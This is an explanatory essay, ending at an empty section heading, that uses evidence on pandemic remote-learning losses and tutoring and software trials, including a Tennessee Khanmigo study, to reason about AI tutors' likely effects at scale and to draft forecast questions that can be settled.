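# What the remote-learning record predicts about AI tutoring at scale

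## Remote learning, AI tutors and the units used to compare them

Remote learning is schooling that pupils received at home, mostly online, while COVID-19 kept school buildings closed in 2020 and 2021. At the peak, in April 2020, about 1.6 billion pupils in more than 190 countries were out of their classrooms, according to *Remote Learning during COVID-19*, a World Bank review by Muñoz-Najar, Gilberto and colleagues (2021). Researchers later tested many of these pupils to estimate the learning deficit, which is the gap between their measured achievement and what they would have achieved in a normal year. The deficit includes both slower progress and forgotten skills.

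An AI tutor is software meant to teach a student by talking with them about their own work. It is built on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to write replies in ordinary language. The online education organisation Khan Academy launched one of the first in American schools, Khanmigo, in 2023. In both remote learning and AI tutoring, a child works at a screen, and much of what the child learns depends on what he or she chooses to do there. This similarity is the reason to ask whether the record of the school closures can help predict how AI tutors will affect achievement across whole school systems.

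### What remote learning consisted of

Muñoz-Najar and colleagues use a survey of education ministries in which 91 percent of countries offered lessons online, 85 percent on television, 82 percent through take-home paper packets and 70 percent by mobile phone. Most countries combined several of these, and the mix depended heavily on national income. Among countries with data, 53 percent of high-income countries relied on the internet alone, while every low-income country used three or more channels.

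Estonia taught through online platforms where teachers and pupils could interact live. Uruguay used software that adjusted to each pupil, on devices every pupil already had. Kenya relied on radio, television and recorded lessons, which gave pupils no way to respond. Sierra Leone followed its radio lessons with a free phone line for questions. Peru, where only 24 percent of households had an internet connection, put its lessons on television, radio and the web and reached almost 85 percent of students. Haiti built an online platform for two exam grades in a country where less than a third of the population used the internet. As of June 2021, nearly 40 percent of the countries in Sub-Saharan Africa had run no remote learning.

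Pupils' own accounts matter because what a ministry offered is a poor guide to what a child received. The OECD's *How learning continued when schools were closed* uses answers from 15-year-olds who took the OECD's international PISA test in 2022. On average across OECD countries, which are mostly rich, 51 percent of students said their school had held live video lessons every day, 46 percent said it had uploaded new material daily, and 45 percent said they had received daily assignments. Only 24 percent said that someone checked every day whether they were doing the work. Students were recalling these events long afterwards, and many skipped the questions, so the figures are better for rough proportions than for fine comparisons.

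The length of closures varied as much as their content. In Japan, 84 percent of students said their school had closed for three months or less, compared with a quarter or fewer in Brazil, Ireland, Jamaica and Latvia. Hours of learning also differed widely within countries. *Inequalities in Children's Experiences of Home Learning during the COVID‐19 Lockdown*, a study of England based on parents' reports, found that nearly half of children spent more than four hours a day learning, while around a fifth of secondary pupils spent less than two. Test results from Estonia and Kenya therefore reflect quite different treatments, although both are called remote learning.

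### How an AI tutor differs from practice software

Schools had teaching software long before large language models. Most of it is adaptive practice software, which estimates what a pupil knows, uses that estimate to choose the next problem, marks the answer and shows a prewritten hint if the answer is wrong. It does not hold open conversations with pupils. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (Vanacore, Closser and colleagues, 2026) describes most of these earlier systems as essentially interactive, adaptive problem sets.

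Suppose a pupil has to find the area of a triangle and enters 48. Practice software marks the answer wrong and shows the hint written in advance for that problem, perhaps the formula. An AI tutor can ask how the pupil got 48. If the pupil replies "6 x 8", the tutor can point out that this is the area of a rectangle and ask what to do next for a triangle, even if nobody foresaw that mistake. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), a study of Khanmigo in Tennessee schools, reproduces an exchange much like this one. *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* (Burns, 2026) makes the same contrast, noting that older rule-based systems struggled whenever a student's question fell outside the paths their designers had laid down.

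AutoTutor, one of the exceptions, could hold a basic conversation well before the current language models, but Vanacore and colleagues note that such systems were expensive to write and limited in what they could discuss. Language models removed most of that expense, and each additional exchange with a student now costs almost nothing. Oreopoulos and Low put the total cost of the Tennessee program at roughly $15 per student per year, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars.

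Products often combine practice software with an AI tutor. Khanmigo, for example, is a chat window beside Khan Academy's ordinary exercises, so a trial of it measures the effect of both together. Other products centre on the conversation, such as Rori, a mathematics tutor that runs on WhatsApp. Burns points out that a school can use an AI tutor during class, either alongside a teacher or in place of the teacher's instruction, and that students can also use one at home.

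### The standard deviation

Studies rarely use the same test, and a four-point gain on one test may be equivalent to a forty-point gain on another. Researchers therefore express gains in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out students' scores are. If a test has an average score of 220 and an SD of 16, and scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of students score between 204 and 236. A program that raises scores on this test by 4 points has an effect of 4/16, or 0.25 SD.

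To see what that means for one student, start in the exact middle, at the 50th percentile, where half of all students score lower. A gain of 0.25 SD takes this student to about the 60th percentile, past a tenth of the other students. The general rule is

new percentile = Φ(z + g),

where z is the student's starting distance from the average in SD, g is the gain in SD, and Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. For the middle student z is 0, and Φ(0.25) is about 0.60. The same gain takes a student from the 10th percentile only to about the 15th, because fewer students are bunched together at that end. J-PAL's *Will Technology Transform Education for the Better?* (2020), an evidence review from a research centre that specialises in randomized trials, gives a short conversion for the middle student: 0.10 SD leads to the 54th percentile, 0.20 to the 58th, 0.30 to the 62nd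 and 0.40 to the 66th. For a sense of scale, Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024), in *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?*, cite an estimate that median mathematics achievement in the United States fell by 0.24 SD in the pandemic.

An SD measures the spread of scores within a group, so the same gain equals more SDs in a group whose scores vary less. Oreopoulos and Low report the same average gain per term as 0.050 SD when they measure it against the comparison students, all of whom had entered remedial mathematics, and as 0.040 SD against everyone in the schools. Kraft and colleagues suspect that this effect inflates the results of some small tutoring programs, which tend to pick similar students.

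### Reading a trial through one school

If a school offers an AI tutor to whoever wants it, users will probably score higher than non-users, but researchers can't tell whether the tutor helped or whether more motivated students signed up. A randomized trial avoids this problem by assigning students, classes or schools to a program by chance, so that researchers can attribute later differences to the program.

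Oreopoulos and Low ran such a trial in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, over two school years, 2024–25 and 2025–26. In each school, a random draw gave one or two of the three grades Khan Academy with Khanmigo during the daily remedial mathematics sessions that the schools already held for weaker students. If the draw picked grade 7, for example, grades 6 and 8 carried on as before. One school's results would prove little, since its seventh graders might just be a strong group, but the trial had 53 such grade groups, and chance differences between them tend to average out.

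Grades 6 and 8 carry on with usual practice, the term for whatever the comparison group receives. It may include other software or other AI. In Tennessee it was a mix of small-group teaching, worksheets and other mathematics programs without conversational AI. Only four of the 18 schools told the researchers that their comparison sessions used no software. The trial therefore measured how much better the Khan Academy package did than a fairly well-equipped alternative. The same package might show a larger effect in a school with nothing else to offer.

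Dose is the time a student spends using a program, rather than the time scheduled for it. The grade 7 timetable has a session of 25 to 40 minutes every day, more than two hours a week, but across the trial, assigned students averaged about 30 minutes a week on Khan Academy. Schools cancelled sessions or used them for testing, and students were sometimes absent. Some students had improved enough to leave the remedial group but were still counted in the average.

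Because some students left, the result can be stated in two ways. The assignment effect, which researchers call the intent-to-treat effect, is the average effect on everyone assigned to a program, whether or not they used it. For grade 7, it covers every student who entered the remedial group, including those who have since left. In the second year of the trial it was 0.084 SD. The participant effect, or treatment-on-the-treated effect, is the estimated effect on those who took part or reached a set amount of use. About 61 percent of the assigned students were still in the sessions that year, so Oreopoulos and Low in effect divide 0.084 by 0.61 to get about 0.14 SD. This assumes that students who had left gained nothing from the program. If they kept some benefit, 0.14 is too high.

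Both numbers are legitimate, but they measure different things, and product announcements tend to report the bigger one. The assignment effect is better suited to forecasts about whole school systems, because a ministry can put a tutor on every timetable but has no way to make every pupil use it. Kraft and colleagues prefer assignment effects for much the same reason.

Dividing an effect by the hours of actual use, or scaling it statistically to those hours, gives the gain per hour, which a forecaster can use to consider what would happen if students used the program more. The trial also accounted for prior attainment, a student's test score before the program begins, so that a grade that started ahead would not be mistaken for one that had learned more. Its outcome measure was the screening test that the district gives all students each term. This is an independent test, meaning that the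 product's maker did not write it (the testing organisation NWEA did) and that students take it without the product's help.

### How large the effects of tutoring and software usually are

People most often judge AI tutors against human tutoring. *The Promise of Tutoring for PreK–12 Learning* (Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan, 2024) pooled 89 randomized trials and found an average effect of 0.288 SD, with 0.290 for literacy and 0.268 for mathematics. That is enough to move the median student to roughly the 61st percentile. Programs did best when the tutors were teachers or teaching assistants, when sessions were held during school at least three days a week, and when the children were young.

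Most of those programs were small, however. Kraft and colleagues gathered 265 trials and found an average effect of 0.42 SD. Among U.S. programs evaluated with third-party standardized tests, those serving 400 to 999 students averaged 0.21 SD, and those serving 1,000 or more averaged 0.16 SD. Larger programs gave each tutor more students and delivered fewer hours, and recent studies suggest that the quality of delivery often declines as well. For judging whether AI tutors can match human tutors across a school system, 0.16 SD is at least as relevant a benchmark as 0.3 SD, because human tutoring has seldom reached 0.3 SD at that scale.

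Oreopoulos and Low report that mathematics practice software usually has an effect of 0.05 to 0.20 SD. They base this range on several individual trials and on *Upgrading Education with Technology* (Escueta, Nickow and colleagues, 2020), the academic review that J-PAL's shorter document summarises. Bernard, Slavin and two co-authors (2024) put the average effect of educational technology on mathematics at 0.12 SD, which is within that range.

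Individual results vary widely. J-PAL counted 30 experimental studies of learning software, of which 20 found a statistically significant benefit, mostly in mathematics. ASSISTments, a homework program, raised scores in Maine by 0.18 SD with less than 30 to 40 minutes of use a week. One trial of an algebra program, Cognitive Tutor, found no effect in its first year and 0.20 SD in its second, while a trial of the same company's geometry course found an effect of -0.19 SD. The largest effect in any big study was 0.63 SD, for SimCalc, a simulation in which seventh graders controlled animated characters by editing mathematical functions. It is hardly typical of software that gives students exercises.

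The Tennessee package had an effect of 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, which is in the lower part of the range for practice software. The effect may be this low partly because many students in the comparison grades were using practice software too.

### The closures as a reference class

A forecaster can begin predicting how a new project will turn out by looking at how similar projects turned out. A city planning a tram line, for example, might check how far earlier tram lines went over budget before it studies its own plans. These past cases are called a reference class. Their average result is a starting estimate, which the forecaster then adjusts for whatever makes the new project different. Most of the difficulty is in choosing which past cases to include.

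The school closures are one candidate for comparison with AI tutoring because they are the largest episode in which children depended on screens and their own initiative to learn. Muñoz-Najar and colleagues call them an "unprecedented global experiment". By contrast, the Tennessee trial, which Oreopoulos and Low believe is the largest of an AI tutor in public schools, involved about 2,700 students. In the OECD's data, at least three quarters of students said they seldom or never lacked a device or an internet connection when they needed one, yet almost half had trouble at least once a week motivating themselves to do schoolwork. An AI tutor that waits for a student to ask a question also depends on the student's initiative. However, the closures had no randomly chosen comparison group, and they took away teachers and classmates at the same time as they moved lessons onto screens. Trials of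 practice software are another candidate. They are far smaller, but schools stayed open and there was a comparison group.

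## Writing a forecast question that can be settled

### The claims people have made

In 1984 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom wrote that one-to-one tutoring could raise achievement by two standard deviations, or "two sigmas", enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 98th. Nearly all of his evidence came from the dissertations of two of his doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. Paul von Hippel of the University of Texas reread both for *Two-Sigma Tutoring*, published in Education Next. Anania and Burke randomly assigned children to ordinary class teaching, to tutoring, or to class teaching with extra quizzes and feedback. After three weeks the tutored children did outscore the ordinary classes by two standard deviations.

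However, the tutored children also received the extra quizzes and feedback. The group that got these without a tutor gained 1.1 SD, so tutoring itself accounts for about 0.9 SD. The tests also covered only the probability or map-making the children had just studied. Von Hippel cites a 1982 review in which tutoring had an average effect of 0.84 SD on narrow tests written by researchers and 0.27 SD on broad standardized tests. The 0.27 SD figure is close to the average Nickow and colleagues found, and large programs have smaller effects still. When Nashville tutored nearly 7,000 students, reading scores rose modestly and math scores did not rise, according to CommonWealth Beacon's *Tutoring effectiveness decreases as programs grow in size*.

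Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, revived Bloom's claim in a 2023 TED talk, predicting that AI would bring "probably the biggest positive transformation that education has ever seen" by giving every student on the planet a personal tutor. In the April 2026 Chalkbeat interview *Why Sal Khan's AI revolution hasn't happened yet, according to Sal Khan*, he said that for a lot of students Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, had been "a non-event" because they hardly used it. He compared the tutor to a person who sits at the back of a classroom and waits for students to ask for help, which most never do. He still expects AI to help, but only as "part of the solution".

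The optimists have a better case than this retreat suggests. Students do seem to learn when they talk with an AI tutor. Oreopoulos and Low describe a Harvard experiment in which a purpose-built AI tutor roughly doubled what undergraduates learned from a physics lesson, and a study in Ghana in which two sessions a week with Rori produced gains of about 0.36 SD. Low use may also be a design fault that companies can fix. For most of the Tennessee trial, students had to click an icon to open Khanmigo. Khan Academy has since built the tutor into the exercises, and its *Learning in the Open* announced that all its partner districts would get the new version in summer 2026. Khan Academy also reports a six-percentage-point improvement from six months of product tests, which it takes to mean that more students learn from each exchange. An optimist can argue that the largest trial measured a product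 that schools no longer use. This is a fair point, but it shows only that the new version might do better, because improvement in a product test may not carry over to an end-of-year test.

### Why "AI tutors will improve education" cannot be scored

In LA School Report's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*, Mark Angel, who runs the company behind the AI reading tutor Amira, says no other scalable form of instruction has shown such consistent benefits in so many independent studies. In the same article, Susanna Loeb, who directs a tutoring research centre at Stanford, says there is no solid research showing that AI tutoring can work at scale in the United States, and that the biggest finding so far is very low take-up. They could both be right, because a tutor can help the children who use it even if most children don't.

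"AI tutors will improve education" has the same problem. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes one study in which a little AI-powered practice may have helped struggling middle schoolers with mathematics, and another in which an AI assistant lowered college students' grades. The prediction may be right about the middle schoolers, but it is wrong about the college students.

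New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, says in *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2026) that he has yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary or middle school students, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit. A month earlier, Oreopoulos and Low had reported gains in middle schools, in a study funded by a foundation, J-PAL and Canadian research councils. But Mamdani could reply that the gains were about the size one would expect from Khan Academy without the AI, and neither side would have to concede anything.

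To prevent this, a forecaster has to settle six things in advance:

- which students the question covers
- which product they use, and in what setting
- which test measures the result
- what the comparison group receives
- how long the program lasts
- whether the result counts everyone assigned or only those who used the product

Any of these can change the answer. Bloom's case shows how much depends on the test, and it also matters whether students can use the AI while taking it. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found that AI tools reliably improve students' work while the students have access to them, but that results are mixed once the tools are gone. It also found that much of the research looks at short-term outcomes, sometimes after a single 20-minute session.

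The choice of comparison matters just as much. The Tennessee package did better than the schools' usual remedial sessions, but *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* (Barshay, 2026) reports no improvement over Khan Academy practice alone. Usual practice also now includes a good deal of AI. In a RAND survey, 62 percent of students said in December 2025 that they used AI for homework, up from 48 percent in May, according to MeriTalk's *AI Use for Homework Jumps*.

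Products also change during a study. On January 29, 2026, partway through the second year of the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open by default. A question that names a product should specify whether later versions count.

### From access to lasting learning

For an AI tutor to raise achievement across a school system, students must have access to it and use it. They must also learn something in each hour of use, be able to do the work without the tutor, and still be able to do it months later. A rough formula multiplies these together:

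lasting effect = a × h × g × w × p

Here a is the share of students with access, h is their average hours of use, and g is the gain per hour seen during practice. The variable w is the share of that gain students keep when they work without the tool, and p is the share of the kept gain that lasts until a later test.

The numbers in this example are invented. If 80 percent of students have access to the tutor, those students average 20 hours a year, and each hour adds 0.01 SD, the average gain across all students during practice is 0.16 SD. If three quarters of that gain remains when students work without the tutor, an exam at the end of the year shows 0.12 SD. If half of that persists, 0.06 SD is left a year later. If students with access averaged only 10 hours, the final figure would be 0.03 SD. The formula treats every hour as equally useful, which is surely wrong in detail, but it shows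 that even a very good tutor achieves little if students rarely use it.

If the gain per hour comes from an independent test, w should be 1 so that the forecaster doesn't subtract the same loss twice. The value of w can also be negative. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment in which high school students with unrestricted access to the language model GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse on exams taken without it. A version limited to tutor-like guidance avoided this harm.

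Bloom's two-sigma result came from an experiment that guaranteed access and use, so it bears on how much students learn from tutoring they receive. Khan's "non-event" is about hours of use.

### Who has access in late 2026

New York City, the largest school district in the United States, has a moratorium on generative AI for students through grade 8 in the 2026–27 school year. It covers nearly 600,000 children, two thirds of the city's enrollment (New York City Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). It has exceptions for students with disabilities, students learning English and some career courses. Up to 50,000 high school students can take part in five pilots. The mathematics pilot uses a coaching program called Edia for no more than 20 minutes a week, or at most 12 hours over a 36-week school year.

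Los Angeles, the country's second-largest school district, has blocked generative AI for all students on district devices. Blume's *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (2026) reports that administrators did this on their own authority and that some school board members learned of it at a committee meeting. Other districts may follow. About half the candidates in Chicago's November school board election signed a pledge for a three-year moratorium, according to Stateline's *The country's two largest school districts have restricted AI for students* (2026).

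By contrast, Miami-Dade, the third-largest district, was introducing Google's Gemini to more than 105,000 high school students by May 2025, after blocking chatbots in 2023 (WLRN, *How Miami schools are leading 100,000 students into the AI future*, 2025). Whether these students have an AI tutor is debatable, because Gemini is a general chatbot, although Valle (2025), writing for Google in *Miami-Dade County Public Schools uses Gemini for Education*, compares its support to a personal tutor. When asked for an essay on *Romeo and Juliet* in a demonstration for principals, Gemini offered to help structure one.

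These policies may not last. Mills Rodrigo (2026) recalls in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* that New York and Los Angeles also blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23, and both were softening their position within months. Bans also don't keep out all AI. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, interviewed Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor who thinks districts can turn off chatbots but will struggle to remove the AI inside search engines and other everyday software. So a forecaster can't assume that students under a ban are working without AI. New York's pilots and Miami-Dade's program are both for high schools, so neither will provide much evidence about younger children.

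### Three specimen questions

> **Question 1.** Will the largest qualifying randomized trial of an AI tutor published in 2027 or 2028 find that assignment to the tutor raised mathematics scores by at least 0.05 SD?

To qualify, a trial must assign at least 2,000 pupils in ordinary schools in a high-income country, last a full school year, and be publicly registered before its results are released. The tutor may come bundled with practice software, and the comparison group gets usual practice. The result must come from an independent test. If the researchers report several estimates, the one they named in advance as their main result counts. If no trial qualifies, the question is void.

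The threshold is the bottom of the usual range for mathematics practice software. Choosing the largest trial limits the influence of small studies with lucky results. New research is appearing quickly. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), the November update to the review by Fesler and colleagues, counts 52 papers with causal evidence, up from 20 in March.

> Question 2 is about a district rollout. When a U.S. district gives an AI tutor to every student in at least one grade, will those students' state mathematics test scores rise by at least 0.05 SD more than those of similar students elsewhere in the first full year?

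The rollout must reach at least 20,000 students, and the result must measure the effect of being assigned the tutor, whether or not students use it. A general chatbot qualifies only if the district has set it up to guide students rather than give them answers. An evaluator independent of the vendor must publish the estimate by the end of 2029. If several evaluations qualify, the one covering the most students settles the question, and if none does, the question is void. If the district withdraws the tutor during the year, its students still count, because withdrawal is one way a rollout can fail.

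The threshold is the same as in Question 1, so the difference between a forecaster's two probabilities mostly reflects how much benefit they expect to be lost when a district runs the program without a research team. The hardest part is finding a fair comparison. Miami-Dade, for example, offers Gemini in all its high schools, so an evaluator there would have to look for similar students in other districts. Requiring an assignment effect also excludes some useful research. Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) announces evaluations covering about 21,000 students in fourteen states, but these wouldn't qualify because they compare students who used a tool with similar students who didn't.

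> Question 3. Will the average U.S. grade 8 mathematics score on the National Assessment of Educational Progress be higher in 2028 than in 2026?

The U.S. government gives this test to a national sample of students, and the official results settle the question. A tie counts as no, and the question is void if either round does not take place. This question is the easiest of the three to settle, but we would learn very little about AI tutors from the answer.

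Suppose that by 2028 one eighth grader in ten has an AI tutor that raises scores by 0.08 SD, about the effect in the second year of the Tennessee trial. The national average would then rise by 0.008 SD, about a thirtieth of the pandemic fall in mathematics. Changes in attendance, teaching or the student population could easily hide a gain that small. So could any drop in scores from students having ordinary chatbots do their homework.

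A rise in the average would be only weak evidence that the tutors work. Suppose that without them, the change in the average between the two tests would be normally distributed around zero with an SD of 0.05. The chance of a rise is then 50 percent if the tutors do nothing and Φ(0.008/0.05), or 56 percent, if they work. A forecaster who thought these two possibilities equally likely should, after seeing a rise, increase the probability that the tutors work only from 50 percent to 0.56/(0.56 + 0.50), or 53 percent.

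For Question 1, if chance errors in the trial's estimate have an SD of 0.03, a tutor with a true effect of 0.08 SD would pass the threshold 84 percent of the time, and one with no effect would pass about 5 percent of the time. If the question resolves yes, the same forecaster should move from 50 percent to roughly 95 percent.

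## Taking a starting estimate from the pandemic studies

A forecaster who uses the school closures as a reference class needs to know how far achievement fell on average and how much the fall varied between places. The fullest answer comes from a meta-analysis by Betthäuser, Bach-Mortensen and Engzell (2023), *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence on learning*, which combines the results of 42 studies from 15 countries. Most of these studies report mathematics and reading separately, and often several grades, so they supply 291 estimates of the learning deficit.

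### What the 42 studies found

Each estimate compares how much pupils learned over some period after the pandemic began with how much comparable pupils learned over a similar period before it:

d = (gain during the pandemic − gain before it) / s

Here s is the standard deviation, pooled over the two periods. If fourth graders usually gain 12 points in a year but gained only 10 in 2020–21, and s is 16 points, then d is −2/16, or −0.125. These children know more than they did a year earlier, but less than they would have known after a normal year.

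This happened in Pittsburgh. Kozakowski, Burnett and Ladinsky, in *Understanding changes in academic achievement and online learning application use*, followed the same pupils from the winter before the closures to the next winter, when the city's schools were teaching remotely. The pupils' scores rose in most grades, but measured against national norms from before the pandemic, the pupils slipped by 0.15 SD in mathematics and 0.10 SD in reading.

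Across all 42 studies, the average deficit is 0.14 SD (95 percent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.17). It is larger in mathematics than in reading by 0.07 SD (0.04 to 0.11). The median estimate is 0.18 SD for mathematics and 0.09 SD for reading. Betthäuser and colleagues suggest that the subjects differ because parents find it easier to help with reading, and because children read for pleasure at home but rarely do mathematics for pleasure. Earlier research on summer holidays, absences and extreme weather found the same difference between the subjects.

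The deficit appeared within months. Betthäuser and colleagues plotted the estimates by test date, from spring 2020 to spring 2022, and found that the deficit had neither closed nor grown substantially. They conclude that schools and families adapted well enough to prevent further losses but not to reverse the early ones.

The evidence for this flat line is weaker than the evidence for the deficit. The rounded confidence interval for the trend runs from −0.01 to 0.00 SD a month, and a slope of only −0.005 SD a month would add 0.12 SD to the deficit in two years. The studies also tested different pupils at different dates, and many schools reopened in between. So a forecaster shouldn't divide the deficit by the number of months since March 2020 to estimate the monthly effect of remote learning.

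### Why the spread matters more than the average

The 42 results range from a deficit of 0.65 SD in early reading in South Africa to a gain of 0.07 SD in reading in Swedish primary schools. I², the share of the variation between results that chance error in the individual studies can't explain, is 99.94 percent, so almost none of the variation comes from which pupils happened to take the tests.

However, I² is a proportion, and it can be enormous even when places differ only a little. If the true results in different places have a standard deviation of 0.1, and each study has a chance error of the same size, then

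I² = 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.1²) = 50 percent.

If the studies are so large that the chance error is only 0.0025, I² rises to 99.94 percent, even though the places differ as much as before. Many of the pandemic studies were this large because they used test records from whole states or countries.

The number a forecaster needs is τ (tau), the standard deviation of the true results between studies. Betthäuser and colleagues report τ² as 0.01, so τ is about 0.1. For a new place that resembles the ones they studied, a rough 95 percent range is therefore

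−0.14 ± 2 × 0.1,

or anything from a deficit of 0.34 SD to a gain of 0.06 SD. This is nearly six times as wide as the interval for the average, and 39 of the 42 results fall inside it. Another hundred studies would tell us the average more precisely, but they would not make South Africa and Sweden any more alike.

The average also depends on where researchers happened to work. Because the places differ so much, the method gives most studies nearly the same weight, whether they tested thousands of pupils or hundreds of thousands. Nineteen of the 42 studies come from the United States or the United Kingdom, and none from a low-income country. Benjamin Fauth, a German education researcher who worked on two of the included studies, praised the design in Science Media Center Germany's *Learning deficit among students during COVID-19 pandemic*. But he warned that some results don't transfer to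 German schools, where he had seen somewhat smaller deficits.

Deficits were much larger in the four middle-income countries, so a forecaster interested in a high-income country can set those countries' estimates aside. The median estimate for high-income countries is 0.12 SD, and the middle half of the estimates runs from 0.05 to 0.20 SD.

### How far to trust the studies

None of these studies could use random assignment, so each had to construct a comparison from earlier years. Betthäuser and colleagues rated the results for risk of bias, using a standard checklist for non-randomized research. Of the 61 studies they assessed, 15 percent had a low risk, 30 percent moderate, 25 percent serious and 30 percent critical. They excluded the 19 studies with a critical risk from the analysis. About 15 of the remaining 42 had a serious risk, but the results held up when they dropped those as well.

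The most common flaws in these studies bias their estimates in opposite directions. Several studies tested fewer disadvantaged pupils after the pandemic began than before, which makes the deficit look too small. In Pittsburgh, for example, pupils who had scored in the bottom quarter in autumn 2019 were slightly less likely to take the test a year later, although Kozakowski and colleagues got very similar results when they estimated the missing scores. Other studies compared only two dates and ignored the longer trend. If scores were already falling before 2020, their estimates include a decline that would have happened without the pandemic. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

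Publication bias seems to be less of a problem. If researchers or journals had held back weak findings, the estimates would bunch just above the usual threshold for statistical significance, but Betthäuser and colleagues found no such bunching. They also searched well beyond journals, and 27 of the 42 studies came from preprint collections, policy websites and citation searches.

### Separating remote teaching from the rest of the pandemic

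The 0.14 SD figure covers everything that happened to children after the pandemic began, including illness, quarantine, family money troubles and isolation from friends, as well as remote lessons. Betthäuser and colleagues had planned to compare pupils by how long their schools closed, but the closure data weren't detailed enough.

American school districts allow a better comparison, because neighbouring districts often made different choices in 2020–21. Jack, Halloran and colleagues (2023), in *Pandemic Schooling Mode and Student Test Scores*, used state test results for grades 3 to 8 in 2,328 districts across 11 states, from 2016 to 2019 and spring 2021. They calculated how much of the 2020–21 school year each district offered full-time classroom teaching, fully remote teaching, or a hybrid of the two. On average, districts offered classroom teaching for 35 percent of the year, hybrid for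 42 percent and remote for 21 percent.

The researchers measured the pass rate, the share of students whom the state counts as proficient. Between 2019 and 2021 it fell by an average of 12.8 percentage points in mathematics and 6.8 points in English. To find out how much of this was due to the way schools taught, they compared the change in each district's pass rate with the change in other districts in the same commuting zone, an area in which people live and work. Districts in the same zone had much the same infections, restrictions and job losses. They also adjusted for unemployment, student demographics, enrolment and the share of students who took the test.

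A year of fully in-person teaching reduced the fall in pass rates by 13.4 points in mathematics and 8.3 points in English, compared with a fully remote year. The standard errors are 1.5 and 1.1 points, so these differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. Hybrid teaching reduced the fall by about 7 points in mathematics and 5 in English. The mathematics result stayed between 12.8 and 14.0 points when the researchers compared districts within whole states or within single counties instead.

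Virginia and Wyoming show why the local comparison is necessary. Virginia's districts were in person for 10 percent of the year, and their mathematics pass rate fell by 34 points. Wyoming's were in person for 87 percent of the year, and their pass rate fell by 4 points. Applying the estimates of Jack and colleagues to each state's mix of in-person, hybrid and remote weeks accounts for only about 7 points of the 30-point difference. The remaining 23 must come from other differences between the two states or their tests.

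As a rough estimate from the same arithmetic, remote and hybrid teaching in 2020–21 accounted for a little under half of the overall fall in pass rates in each subject. With the average mix of teaching, mathematics pass rates would be about 5.6 points lower than after a full year in person, out of an actual fall of 12.8, and English pass rates about 3.1 points lower, out of 6.8. The true share for remote teaching is probably higher, because nearly all schools had also closed in spring 2020, which left no open districts to compare with.

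The effect on a child who actually learned remotely may have been larger for two other reasons. First, districts that opened their classrooms often let families stay remote, so the comparison measures what districts offered rather than what each child did. In trial terms, it is closer to an assignment effect than to a participant effect. Second, test participation fell more in remote districts, and state reports suggest that the missing students were disproportionately from groups that tend to score lower. The adjustment for participation may not fully correct for this.

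But districts that offered more classroom teaching already had higher pass rates before the pandemic, and they had fewer Black and Hispanic students. Comparing each district with its own past removes the effect of lasting differences like these, but not of differences in how well families coped with that particular year. Jack and colleagues accept that they can't rule out such differences. Still, to explain a gap of 13 points, an unmeasured cause would have to differ greatly between neighbouring districts, in line with their opening decisions.

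Converting a drop in pass rates into SD depends on how many students are near the pass mark. If half the students would otherwise have passed and scores follow a bell curve, a 13.4-point drop is about 0.34 SD, and an 8.3-point drop is about 0.21 SD. These figures are larger than 0.14 SD partly because they compare a fully remote year with a fully in-person one, while the average district had a mixture.

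### Recovery since 2022

The meta-analysis ends in mid-2022. Researchers at Harvard, Stanford and Dartmouth have since tracked the U.S. recovery in a yearly report called the Education Scorecard, which puts state test results on a common national scale. It measures losses in grade levels, each roughly what students learn in a school year. Between spring 2019 and spring 2022, the average student in grades 3 to 8 lost half a grade level in mathematics and a quarter in reading, according to the Education Writers Association's *Education Recovery Scorecard*.

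The *Education Recovery Scorecard*, from Harvard University's Center for Education Policy Research, found that the average student in spring 2024 was nearly half a grade level behind in both mathematics and reading, and that reading had fallen further since 2022. The latest edition, from May 2026, adds results for spring 2025. CBS News reports that students were still nearly half a grade level behind in reading and only slightly better off in mathematics.

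This is a poor result for mathematics, given that improvement resumed as soon as the worst of the pandemic was over. Harvard Graduate School of Education's *New Education Scorecard Finds “U-Shaped Recovery”* (2026) reports that mathematics improved as fast each year from 2022 to 2024 as it had before 2013. But that pace was slow. Students gained a little more than two grade levels between the early 1990s and 2013, about a tenth of a grade level a year, so making up half a grade level would take roughly five years. Reading showed its first signs of a turnaround only in 2025.

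Absence from school has also slowed the recovery, though only slightly. In 2024–25, 23 percent of students were chronically absent, compared with 15 percent before the pandemic. The researchers estimate that normal attendance would have added 0.03 to 0.05 grade levels to the recovery.

Federal tests are no more encouraging. One version of the National Assessment of Educational Progress dates back to the early 1970s, and students last took it between October 2024 and March 2025. IBTimes UK's *Federal Test Data Shows US Students Are Still Behind Pre-Pandemic Levels* reports that 13-year-olds remained below their 2020 scores in both reading and math, with no significant change since 2023. Most of these students were eight or nine when schools closed.

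International scores in mathematics and reading have kept falling. The OECD's *International launch of PISA 2025* (2026) reports that the average mathematics score in OECD countries dropped by 9 points between 2022 and 2025, after a record fall of 15 points between 2018 and 2022. Reading dropped by 14 points, after losing 10 in the previous round, according to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*. One SD in PISA is about 100 points, so reading fell by about 0.14 SD in three years of open schools, as much as the average deficit in the meta-analysis. Science scores did not change. The American results need particular caution because too few schools responded and the OECD could not rule out bias in either direction (Chalkbeat's *U.S. moves up in PISA test score rankings because other countries are doing worse* (2026)).

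### How much of the gap still comes from the closures

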